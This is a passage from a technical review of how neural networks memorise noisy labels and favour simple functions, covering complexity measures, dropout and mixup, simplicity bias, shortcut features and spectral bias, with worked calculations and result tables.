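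The search can also fail, and the image then counts as not critical, so the measured ratio is a lower limit on the true one. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, calculated exact points on decision boundaries and concluded that the usual ways of searching for adversarial examples could be improved. If nearby boundaries are easier to find in networks trained on noise, part of the difference in CSR could come from the search. Arpit and colleagues tried other radii, though, and reached the same conclusions.

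Besides CSR, the group measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In the abstract of their workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues report that networks trained on real data learn simpler functions "as measured by the sharpness of the loss function at convergence". A measurement made at convergence, when training has settled, cannot show whether the networks learned simple functions first.

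Sharpness has a more basic weakness, which Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) described in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. The same function can have a sharp or a flat loss, depending on which weights produce it. Suppose a two-weight network computes f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and the only training example has input 1 and right answer 1. With the loss ½(f(x) − 1)², the weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 fit the example exactly, and so do w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input. Yet the curvature of the loss, summed over the two weights, is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. CSR avoids this problem because it depends only on the network's answers.

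### Other measurements of complexity during training

Few later measurements show complexity rising steadily throughout training. In many, complexity falls at some stage, and when it falls depends on what the researchers measured.

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues trained networks on correctly labelled data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and estimated the distance from images to the nearest decision boundary after every epoch. Before training, the images were very close to a boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then shrank for the rest of training. If short distances indicate complexity, the function became simpler at first and more complex afterwards. The distances kept shrinking while test error was still falling, which Mickisch and colleagues took as evidence that overfitting was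 not the cause.

They saw no significant difference between training and test images, whereas Arpit and colleagues found that CSR on training images eventually fell. Both findings could be right, because an average distance and a count of very close points can move in different directions. If two images start 0.2 and 10 from a boundary and end up 1 and 4 from it, their average distance roughly halves, but the number within 0.3 falls from one to zero.

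Other groups counted linear regions. Many networks use units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Such a network divides the input space into these regions and computes a linear function within each. Crossing from one region into another changes the slope of the output but doesn't always change the predicted class, so linear regions differ from the decision regions that motivated CSR.

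Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted the linear regions along straight lines through the MNIST input space. The number fell slightly early in training and then rebounded, but it stayed close to the number of units in the network throughout. They speculated that, consistent with the account of Arpit and colleagues, regions grow while a network learns general patterns and shrink while it memorises individual examples. Their training labels were correct, so wrong labels cannot explain the rebound.

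Training for much longer adds another stage. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimated how many of these region boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood of each data point. The count fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training set, and then fell again as the region boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. With random labels, the rise lasted longer when there were more training examples, as we would expect if memorisation causes part of the rise. Humayun and colleagues could not explain why the second fall comes so late.

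Their results also depended on the architecture. Batch normalisation removed the early fall, and the count kept rising in a ResNet trained with it on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network of Arpit and colleagues also used batch normalisation, which may be one reason they saw no early fall in CSR. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports a gradual rise, in networks that learned to control simulated bodies. The number of region boundaries crossed in a fixed-length episode grew by about 50% over training.

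Region counts are a doubtful measure of complexity. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports that region density grows steadily with network size, and concludes that density is unsuitable for judging a trained network's complexity.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, measured how quickly the loss changes when a training image changes slightly, which is sharpness with respect to the input instead of the weights. This sharpness rose to a peak and then declined with further training, and the peak was higher around mislabelled images. Large networks predicted the wrong labels smoothly over wide areas around the mislabelled images, rather than in a narrow spike around each one. A network that has memorised noise can therefore look simple close to its training points. Gamba and colleagues also found that a smoother function did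 not always generalise better.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied the numbers a network computes for each image in its second-to-last layer. They estimated how many dimensions the images occupy there from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, the dimension is 2, and eight times as many means 3. With correct labels, the estimate fell during training and then stabilised. With 40% of the labels wrong, it fell less far and then rose while test accuracy declined. Unlike CSR, this measure separates learning from memorising, since it rises only with wrong labels. Ma and colleagues suggested that a mislabelled image ends up among images of another class, where it is an outlier that takes extra dimensions to accommodate.

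Stephenson and colleagues also measured dimension, but for whole groups of images. After their networks had memorised random labels, images with the same label formed more compact groups of lower dimension in the last layers, while the early layers had hardly changed. Memorisation can therefore raise the estimated dimension around single images and lower it for all images with the same label. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored much of the lost generalisation.

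Ma and colleagues also used CSR to compare training methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% and 60% wrong labels. Their method gradually replaces the given labels with the network's predictions once the dimension starts to rise. It produced a much lower CSR than the others and the highest test accuracy, and they concluded that simpler functions generalise better. But the link looks weaker in their accuracy figures. With 40% wrong labels, their method reached 83.36% and a rival with a clearly higher CSR reached 82.84%.

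Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the complexity of the class probabilities a network outputs. Their formula multiplies the uncertainty of a prediction by its distance from a uniform guess, both scaled from 0 to 1. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction scores 1 × 0 = 0, a fully certain prediction scores 0 × 1 = 0, and an 80/20 prediction scores about 0.72 × 0.36 = 0.26.

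In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiments, the average score rose to a peak and then fell. When up to 40% of the labels were wrong, the peak came before the network began to memorise them. At higher noise levels, it came while the memorised fraction grew from 10% to 90%. This fraction is the share of mislabelled examples for which the network predicts the wrong label given in training. The score is zero for both a pure guess and a certain answer, so it is bound to rise and fall as a network gains confidence. At the higher noise levels, the peak coincided with an average confidence of about 0.6, and Baygorrea and Gomes could not separate it from memorisation.

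### Dropout and other ways to slow memorisation

If a network learns shared patterns and memorises noise in different ways, some change to the training procedure might hinder one more than the other. Arpit and colleagues tested this with six regularisers, each at several strengths:

- dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step
- dropout applied to the input pixels
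- random noise added to the input pixels
- random noise added to the values inside the network
- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero
- dropout combined with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered images found by the search described above

For each regulariser and strength, Arpit et al. trained one convolutional network on the real CIFAR-10 labels and another on random labels. They then compared the best validation accuracy on real labels with the final training accuracy on random ones. A useful regulariser would greatly lower accuracy on random labels but leave accuracy on real ones almost unchanged. Dropout came closest to this, especially when combined with adversarial training.

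The paper does not test why dropout has this effect. It notes that dropout was already known to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new, and suggests that dropout generally helps networks retain patterns. One possible explanation is that a memorised label depends on a particular set of units, which dropout keeps disrupting, and only one training example can restore it. The network could keep relearning a shared pattern because many examples support it.

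This result qualifies the conclusions of Zhang and colleagues but does not contradict their finding that networks can generalise well without regularisation. Zhang and colleagues had also found that networks could fit random labels even with regularisers, although a small Alexnet with weight decay failed to do so on CIFAR-10. Arpit and colleagues showed that a well-chosen regulariser can make such fitting much slower, which they described as control over the speed of memorisation. Longer training might have reduced the effect, because training accuracy at the end of a run cannot distinguish slow memorisation from none.

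Dropout does not always have this effect, at least at the strength Zhang and colleagues used. On ImageNet with random labels, weight decay alone lowered their network's training accuracy from 95.20% to 87.81%. With both weight decay and dropout, accuracy was 91.18%, which means the network memorised the labels slightly better than with weight decay alone.

Arpit and colleagues compared separate networks trained on real and random labels. The paper *mixup* tested dropout on mixtures of the two and compared it with a new method, also called mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. All figures are error rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs.

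| Labels replaced | Method | Test error | Training error, original labels | Training error, replaced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Neither | 16.6 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 20% | Dropout | 10.4 | 5.26 | 83.55 |
| 20% | mixup | 6.4 | 2.27 | 86.32 |
| 50% | Neither | 44.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50% | Dropout | 15.5 | 12.71 | 86.98 |
| 50% | mixup | 12.7 | 5.84 | 85.71 |
| 80% | Neither | 73.9 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
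| 80% | Dropout | 35.1 | 29.84 | 86.37 |
| 80% | mixup | 30.9 | 18.92 | 85.44 |

A network that ignored the replaced labels would have an error of about 90% on them, so dropout prevented nearly all memorisation in these runs. Dropout also kept the network from fitting many of the original labels, almost 30% of them at the highest noise level. Mixup prevented memorisation about as well and left fewer of the original labels unfitted. Combining mixup and dropout gave the lowest test errors with 50% and 80% of the labels replaced, at 10.9% and 24.8% respectively.

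## The linear part of a task is learned first, even when it misleads

The measures of complexity in the last section often gave conflicting results on whether a network's function grows more complex during training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) avoided choosing such a measure by taking a classifier that is simple by almost any standard and asking how much of a network's success it could account for at each stage of training. The conference version of the paper is cited as Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019).

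Their simple classifier was linear, which means it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. With only two pixels, its decision boundary would be a straight line.

### Performance correlation

Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time but on different inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues used mutual information instead. The mutual information between a classifier's answer F and the true label Y, written I(F;Y), is the amount by which knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. With two equally common classes, the uncertainty about a label is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes, the uncertainty that remains once we know its answer is

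−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits

so I(F;Y) is about 0.278 bits.

Let F now be the network's answer and L the answer of a linear classifier. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L) is what F adds for someone who already knows L. Subtracting it from I(F;Y) leaves the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains, which Nakkiran and colleagues call the performance correlation:

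μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Suppose both classifiers are 80% accurate. If they give the same answer to every input, F adds nothing to the linear classifier L, which explains all 0.278 bits.

If the network F and the linear classifier L make independent errors, they are both right on 64% of inputs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.323 bits. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is a full bit. The average is 0.68 × 0.323 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 0.54 bits. Knowing L alone leaves 0.722 bits, so F adds about 0.18 bits. L therefore explains only about 0.096 of F's 0.278 bits.

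That is still about a third of the total, although the two classifiers share nothing except being right most of the time. A high performance correlation therefore means little unless we compare it with that of an equally accurate classifier that makes its errors at random.

### Linear first, then retained

Nakkiran and colleagues claimed that early in training, a linear classifier explains almost all of the network's performance, until the network is about as good as that classifier. They also claimed that the network keeps what it learned in this phase, even if training continues until it fits every training example.

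They tested the claims on four two-class tasks, using plain SGD with a small learning rate and no regularisation. The early phase ended when the network first predicted test labels as well as the linear classifier did. The last two columns show what share of the network's performance at that point each comparison classifier explained.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Explained by the linear classifier | Explained by a random classifier of equal accuracy |
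|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | about 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | about 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | about 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data, a line plus a sine wave | about 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text gives the figures 0.80 and 0.31 for the task with the first and last five classes, but its appendix gives them for animals and objects, as this report does. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the calculation above gives a share of 0.02 to 0.03 for two classifiers with 58% accuracy and independent errors, far below 0.31.

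In all four tasks, the linear classifier explained much more than chance agreement would. The evidence is weakest for the task of telling the first five classes from the last five, where many linear classifiers do about equally well. Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by training it to imitate the network at the end of the early phase, which favours agreement. The early phase also covers little of what a network can learn on this task, since it ends at about 58% accuracy, while an 18-layer ResNet eventually exceeds 90%.

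After the early phase, the performance correlation stayed level while the networks kept improving, and it did not fall when they fitted the whole training set. Nakkiran and colleagues took this as a partial explanation of generalisation, because a network that still gets right what a linear classifier gets right will do at least roughly as well as that classifier on new data.

They also proved a version of the second claim for a simplified case, which shows how a model can memorise noise without losing a pattern. Each example has one coordinate that gives the correct label 90% of the time, and a private coordinate that it almost never shares with another example. The model is linear, its weights start at zero, and training adjusts them until every training example scores 1 in favour of its given label. The weight on the shared coordinate ends up close to 0.8. For a training example that fits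 the pattern, the private coordinate supplies the missing 0.2. For an exception, the shared coordinate contributes −0.8, so the private one has to supply 1.8. A new example's private coordinate did not appear in training, so its weight is still zero. Only the shared coordinate affects the score, and the model is right 90% of the time.

Memorisation is harmless here because it uses coordinates that new examples do not use. Photographs have no such coordinates. In *mixup*, the test error of an 18-layer ResNet more than doubled as it fitted random labels, so the network evidently lost much of what it had learned.

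The claim that networks learn the linear part of a task first is about which inputs a network gets right, not the shape of its decision boundary. In one of the group's examples, a small network's predictions on the data closely matched those of a linear classifier after a few hundred steps, although its boundary was far from linear in regions without training examples. Results on the shape of the boundary, such as the distances that Mickisch and colleagues measured, therefore neither support nor contradict the claim.

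Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that after the linear phase, the network goes on to learn a series of increasingly complex classifiers. To test this, they compared the ResNet with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. These networks explained between 0.68 and 0.72 of the ResNet's performance at the corresponding stages, while random classifiers of equal accuracy explained 0.20 to 0.40. The phases were harder to tell apart for the four- and six-layer networks. The group acknowledged that the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity, and left open the question of why linear learning comes first.

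### When the simple feature is the wrong one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that a preference for simple features can do harm. They give the example of a classifier that has to distinguish white swans from bears. Colour is enough for most pictures but fails for polar bears, while shape works for nearly all pictures but requires a more complicated function. They built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was and how well it predicted the label.

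Each coordinate of their artificial inputs is a separate feature. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate across five regions of the coordinate, so a classifier needs four thresholds. A 7-slab feature needs six. The group measures a feature's complexity by the number of thresholds it requires.

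One dataset had a linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks the feature's connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's performance to chance. Shuffling all the 5-slab features at once had no effect on its answers and hardly changed its scores. The same happened with 249 complex features and a wide network.

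The networks could learn the complex features, because when the group removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the others. Networks also preferred the simpler feature when none was linear. Given one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, they relied only on the 5-slab feature. These results held for several architectures and optimisers, and with weight decay or dropout. Dropout had slowed memorisation of random labels in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, but it did not make networks use more of the available patterns.

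Shah and colleagues obtained a similar result with pictures. They placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing every zero with an automobile and every one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these combined images with 100% accuracy, but they relied only on the digit. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their accuracy, although one of these networks could tell automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

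Ignoring the other features doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the simple feature remains reliable, but it does make the network fragile. A classifier that combined all 50 features would change its answer only if many of them changed, whereas one that relies on a single feature fails as soon as that feature does. The group searched for one small alteration that would fool a network on many inputs, and more than 99% of the alteration they found fell on the simplest feature. A network can also be highly confident in an answer that all the complex features contradict.

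The bias also reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the linear feature was unrelated to the label in a tenth of the examples. Using that feature alone could therefore give at most 95% accuracy, while using any one of the 7-slab features could still give 100%. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached 94% to 95% on the test set, and tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not improve this.

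The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had also fitted most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong. Shuffling the linear feature still reduced them to guessing, so they had not learned the slabs and had apparently memorised these examples instead. This is the sequence that Arpit and colleagues described, a simple pattern followed by memorisation, except that the networks skipped better patterns in between. It is also a counterexample to the idea that networks always move on from simple classifiers to more complex ones that generalise.

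The error left by the best linear classifier may explain some of the difference from the tasks of Nakkiran and colleagues. Once a linear feature classifies every training example correctly, the loss is low and SGD changes the weights little. The best linear classifier got between 13% and 42% of examples wrong in their tasks but only 5% here, which may have been too few for the network to learn the slabs before it memorised those examples.

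### How far the result extends

An obvious objection is that these datasets are artificial. Real photographs mix simple and complex features, and it is unclear what counts as one feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers use partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define the term for networks with one hidden layer and establish that the bias occurs in those networks.

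Shah and colleagues had themselves studied such networks on data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. They proved that, with d coordinates in total, training makes the weights on the linear coordinate roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate. This holds even if the two classes lie much closer together along the linear coordinate, so that relying on it makes the classifier less robust.

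Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, extended the theory to data that no linear classifier can separate. They proved that in a two-layer network with very small starting weights, the hidden units that matter line up early in training along a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of hidden units. For data in which one class lies near the horizontal axis and the other near the vertical axis, they also showed that the effect grows stronger late in training. This second result relies on an assumption about a network with four hidden units, which they tested by experiment but did not prove.

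To see whether late training has this effect on images, they extended the pairs of digits and photographs to all ten classes. During training, each digit always appeared with the same kind of object. In the test set the pairing was random, and the task was to name the object in the photograph. At intervals during training, they fitted a simple classifier to the values in the last hidden layer of an 18-layer ResNet. The classifier's accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, then dropped by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. A ResNet trained on photographs alone reached about 90%.

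An accuracy of 45% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the hidden layer still carried some information about the photographs. This is consistent with the earlier result that replacing the photographs left the network's answers unchanged, because a hidden layer can carry information that doesn't affect the output. The late drop is also compatible with the retention that Nakkiran and colleagues found, since networks may keep the simple features they learned early and gradually lose the more complex ones that they don't need for the training set.

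*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can make a model less accurate for one group than for another even when both are equally common in the data and there is no obvious shortcut. It is enough that one group is more complex for the model.

### When more data moves a network off a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a water background in pictures of waterbirds. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much data a network needs before it switches from a shortcut to a more complex feature.

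They treated learning as a problem of compression. Someone wants to send the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a model and then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (average bits per label, given the model)

Each label takes on average −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so better predictions shorten the second part of the message. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the shortest total message.

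Suppose a model based on background colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs another 0.8 bits to send each label, while a model based on shape takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.2 per label. With 500 examples, colour needs 100 + 400 = 500 bits and shape needs 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, so colour is the better choice. With 5,000 examples, the totals are 4,100 and 2,000, so shape is better. The switch comes at 1,500 examples, where shape's total saving, at 0.6 bits per label, equals the 900 extra bits needed to describe it.

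However, more data does not always help. Suppose a third, even more complex feature predicts the training labels better than shape, but only in the places where the data came from. With enough examples, its better predictions also outweigh its added complexity, and the network should then stop relying on shape, which would have worked elsewhere. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a network more robust.

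They tested both predictions on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5:

- In one version, the digit's shape determined the label and its colour matched the label in 75% of cases. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.
- In the other version, shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself but gave the label exactly when combined with a watermark at the edge of the image. To use it, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate sizes and moved to the watermarks at large ones.

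The group varied the noise in the features and the number of watermarks, and compared the predicted training set size at each switch with the actual size. The correlation was 0.976. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the calculation gives a sudden switch.

The definition of "simple" used here limits what the result explains. Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of a model by training networks on more and more examples of a single feature and adding up their excess loss before they had learned it. A simple feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The calculation correctly combines the description lengths for separate features to predict which one the network will favour, but it does not explain why colour is easier for the network than shape. The tests also used only small fully connected networks and features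 that the experimenters could separate completely.

Every network trained until it stopped improving, so the results concern the size of the training set, not the order of learning within one run. They are still relevant to the networks of Shah and colleagues that kept relying on an unreliable linear feature. That feature is no better than a coin toss for a tenth of the examples, so describing the labels with it takes about 0.1 extra bits per label. The training set would need ten more examples to offset each additional bit that the slabs take to describe. A much larger training set might therefore have moved those networks to the slabs. If it didn't, SGD would not be finding the shortest description in that case.

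### Which tasks the bias helps

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also changed the strength of the bias and measured the effect on different tasks. They used a training procedure to design the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Most networks use the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and earlier work had traced the simplicity bias to it. For image classification, the best functions they found were nearly identical to the ReLU and a close relative, the GeLU. For several other tasks they found better functions, which made the network favour more complex solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues give data in tables as one example.

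Even within image classification, tasks differ in how much simplicity bias they need. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. In those built on ResNets, they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function whose shape depends on a number β. Lower values of β strengthened the bias, which they measured by how much more the model responds to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail. They then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-50 version in per cent. CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are test sets of other photographs with the same ten classes, and PGD is a gradient-based search for adversarial examples.

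| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary ReLU) | 96.01 | 90.20 | 86.00 | 41.21 |
| 0.9 | 96.23 | 90.90 | 86.00 | 40.68 |
| 0.8 | 96.36 | 91.35 | 87.65 | 28.07 |
| 0.7 | 96.69 | 92.30 | 87.15 | 26.59 |

A stronger bias raised accuracy on new photographs by one or two percentage points but made the model much easier to attack. On pictures from wildlife cameras, the best setting was closer to the ordinary ReLU, perhaps because those pictures contain more relevant detail. A vision transformer, which already had a stronger bias than the ResNets, did best on the wildlife pictures when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias.

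Shah and colleagues had suggested that the bias causes both vulnerability to attacks and poor performance when the data change. The results under PGD and most other gradient-based attacks agree with the first suggestion, while the results on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 seem to contradict the second. But these datasets do not deliberately break the link between a simple feature and the label, as shuffling a feature does. A preference for simple features can help with moderately different photographs and still cause severe failures when the preferred feature no longer predicts the label.

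### Does a preference for simplicity explain generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct the argument that networks generalise because training favours simple functions. First, many functions fit the training set perfectly, so SGD must be biased towards some of them. Researchers then describe this as a bias towards simplicity, which may mean small weights, smoothness or a short description. Finally, they claim that simpler functions generalise better, often appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

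They object to the last step, which no theorem supports. The capacity explanation also favours simplicity, but in the set of candidate functions as a whole. It does not assume the world is simple, and it applies to a small set even if every function in it is extremely complicated.

A set of simple-looking functions can also be too flexible. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but there are sets of points of any size for which every possible labelling can be reproduced by choosing the right α. Whether a single function looks simple also depends on the language used to describe it. In ordinary coordinates, a straight line has a shorter formula than a circle around the origin. In polar coordinates, which give a point's distance and direction from the origin, the circle's formula is as short as "distance = 1". Anyone who prefers simple functions therefore also has to justify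 the language used to describe them.

A defender could reply that every learning method has to favour some functions over others, even in the classical theory, where someone has to choose the set of candidates. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but think it matters that a poor choice of a small set shows up as a high training error, while a network that fits everything perfectly gives no such warning. The explanation then depends entirely on the network preferring the right functions.

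Another possible reply is that some theorems do apply to individual functions. Some bounds on the error of a single trained network are tighter if the network can be compressed, and their supporters present them as a form of Occam's razor. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these bounds depend on an earlier choice of which functions count as likely. They are tight only if such functions fit the data, which is again an assumption about the data.

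They discuss three ways to fill the gap, without endorsing any of them:

- The world itself might be simple. This is a very strong assumption, and the success of deep learning cannot both support it and be explained by it.
- People might produce datasets with simple patterns through the way they collect and classify things. This is less convincing for text from the internet, which developers use largely as they find it.
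- Simplicity might be a good guide only in certain fields. Images, for instance, have characteristic statistical regularities that networks may be well suited to exploit. This is the most modest proposal, and it gives up the idea of a general principle.

The experiments in this section fit the last proposal best. Teney and colleagues found that the bias built into the ReLU helps on images but hurts on some other tasks. In the artificial data of Shah and colleagues, networks preferred the linear feature whether it was perfectly reliable or wrong in 5% of cases, and they generalised only as well as that feature allowed. Likewise, early linear learning leads to useful predictions on CIFAR-10 because of the photographs, not SGD. A linear classifier can separate the animals in them from the objects with about 75% accuracy.

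## Low frequencies and simple input statistics are learned first

Comparing a network with a linear classifier is useful early in training, but much of what the network learns later is not linear. Two other measures of simplicity have many levels, so they can describe more of the order in which a network learns. One is how quickly a function varies as its input changes, and the other is how many pixels a classifier has to use together.

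### Slow and fast waves

Almost any function can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, trained a network on the sum of two sine waves, with 4 and 14 cycles over the same range. After 50 epochs, the network had fitted only the 4-cycle wave. It needed about 22,000 epochs to fit both.

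This tendency is known as spectral bias, a name used by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). Devansh Arpit was a co-author, and the group saw the work as a first step towards formalising the 2017 findings. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network learned the waves from lowest to highest frequency when they all had the same amplitude. It did the same when the amplitudes increased from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, even though the fastest wave then accounted for a hundred times as much of the squared error as the slowest.

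After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that many weights have to work together precisely to produce a fast wave.

### Label noise of different frequencies

The frequencies of a function on MNIST images are very expensive to calculate, because each image has so many pixels. Rahaman and colleagues therefore varied the frequency of the noise instead. They took two classes of digits, gave them the targets 0 and 1, and added to each target the noise

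β sin(k‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, β is the strength of the noise and k its frequency. If k is small, similar images receive similar noise. If k is large, even similar images can receive very different noise.

The network fitted low-frequency noise readily, and stronger noise of this kind raised the lowest validation loss it reached. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss fell early in training and then rose as the network fitted the noise. Making this noise stronger hardly changed the lowest validation loss. In another experiment, which used a generalised definition of frequency, the network matched the noise-free targets after about 200 steps, when the validation loss was lowest.

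These results narrow the 2017 claim. A target is slow to learn if it changes abruptly between similar images, whether or not it is correct. Independent random labels contain all frequencies equally on average, so networks learn much of this noise late. Errors that vary gradually between similar images would not be delayed in this way.

### Why slow waves come first

The usual explanation follows the errors on the training examples instead of the weights. Let uᵢ be the network's output for example i, yᵢ the target and eᵢ = uᵢ − yᵢ the error, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with learning rate λ changes the weights by −λ Σⱼ eⱼ∇uⱼ. A small change in the weights alters output i by approximately its product with ∇uᵢ, so the new error is

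eᵢ(next) ≈ eᵢ − λ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼeⱼ, with Hᵢⱼ = ∇uᵢ · ∇uⱼ

Hᵢⱼ measures how much a training step on example j changes the network's output on example i. The matrix H of these numbers is called the neural tangent kernel. It stays almost constant in extremely wide networks because their weights barely move during training.

An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors that H rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue s is the factor by which H rescales it. If the errors contain this pattern with size c, each step multiplies c by 1 − λs. After t steps,

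c(t) = (1 − λs)ᵗ c(0)

Any set of errors can be written as a sum of eigenvectors, and each part shrinks at its own rate. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that this happens when sufficiently wide networks are trained.

For a two-layer network and data spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and Basri and colleagues calculated that the eigenvalue for frequency k falls roughly as 1/k². If λs is 0.1 for one wave, it is about 0.001 for a wave with ten times the frequency. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the error in the low-frequency wave is left, compared with 95% of the error in the high-frequency wave. The high-frequency wave needs about 5,300 steps to reach 0.5%.

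The time to learn a wave of frequency k should therefore grow as k². Basri and colleagues measured growth between k^1.94 and k^2.15 in four kinds of network, including one with ten hidden layers. Under the k² formula, a wave of frequency 14 takes only about 12 times as long to learn as one of frequency 4, so the much larger gap in the two-wave experiment must have had other causes as well.

The derivation does not imply that every network learns low frequencies easily, because H depends on the architecture and the data. Basri and colleagues showed this by removing the bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to the input of each unit. A two-layer network without them cannot represent waves with odd frequencies of 3 or more. It could match 51 points taken from a wave of frequency 3 only by combining waves of even frequency, and its output between the points was badly wrong. The same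 network did not have this problem with a wave of frequency 4.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, training changes that raised test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. On ImageNet, the functions also had higher frequencies in classes with more varied images. A good classifier apparently varies little within a class but changes quickly where necessary.

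### From class averages to higher-order statistics

The other measure concerns the images, not the function. First-order statistics describe each pixel separately, for example by its average brightness in pictures of ships. Second-order statistics, such as covariances, describe whether two pixels tend to be bright together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels.

Suppose three pixels can each be +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 in class A and −1 in class B. If all allowed combinations are equally common, then in both classes every pixel averages zero and no two pixels are correlated. Only a classifier that uses all three pixels can do better than guessing.

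Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks first use the class averages, then the covariances, and only later the higher-order statistics. To test this, they made artificial copies of CIFAR-10, called clones. For the simplest clone in the table below, they drew the images of each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and covariances as the real class. This distribution has no higher-order structure, so the images look nothing like ships or cats.

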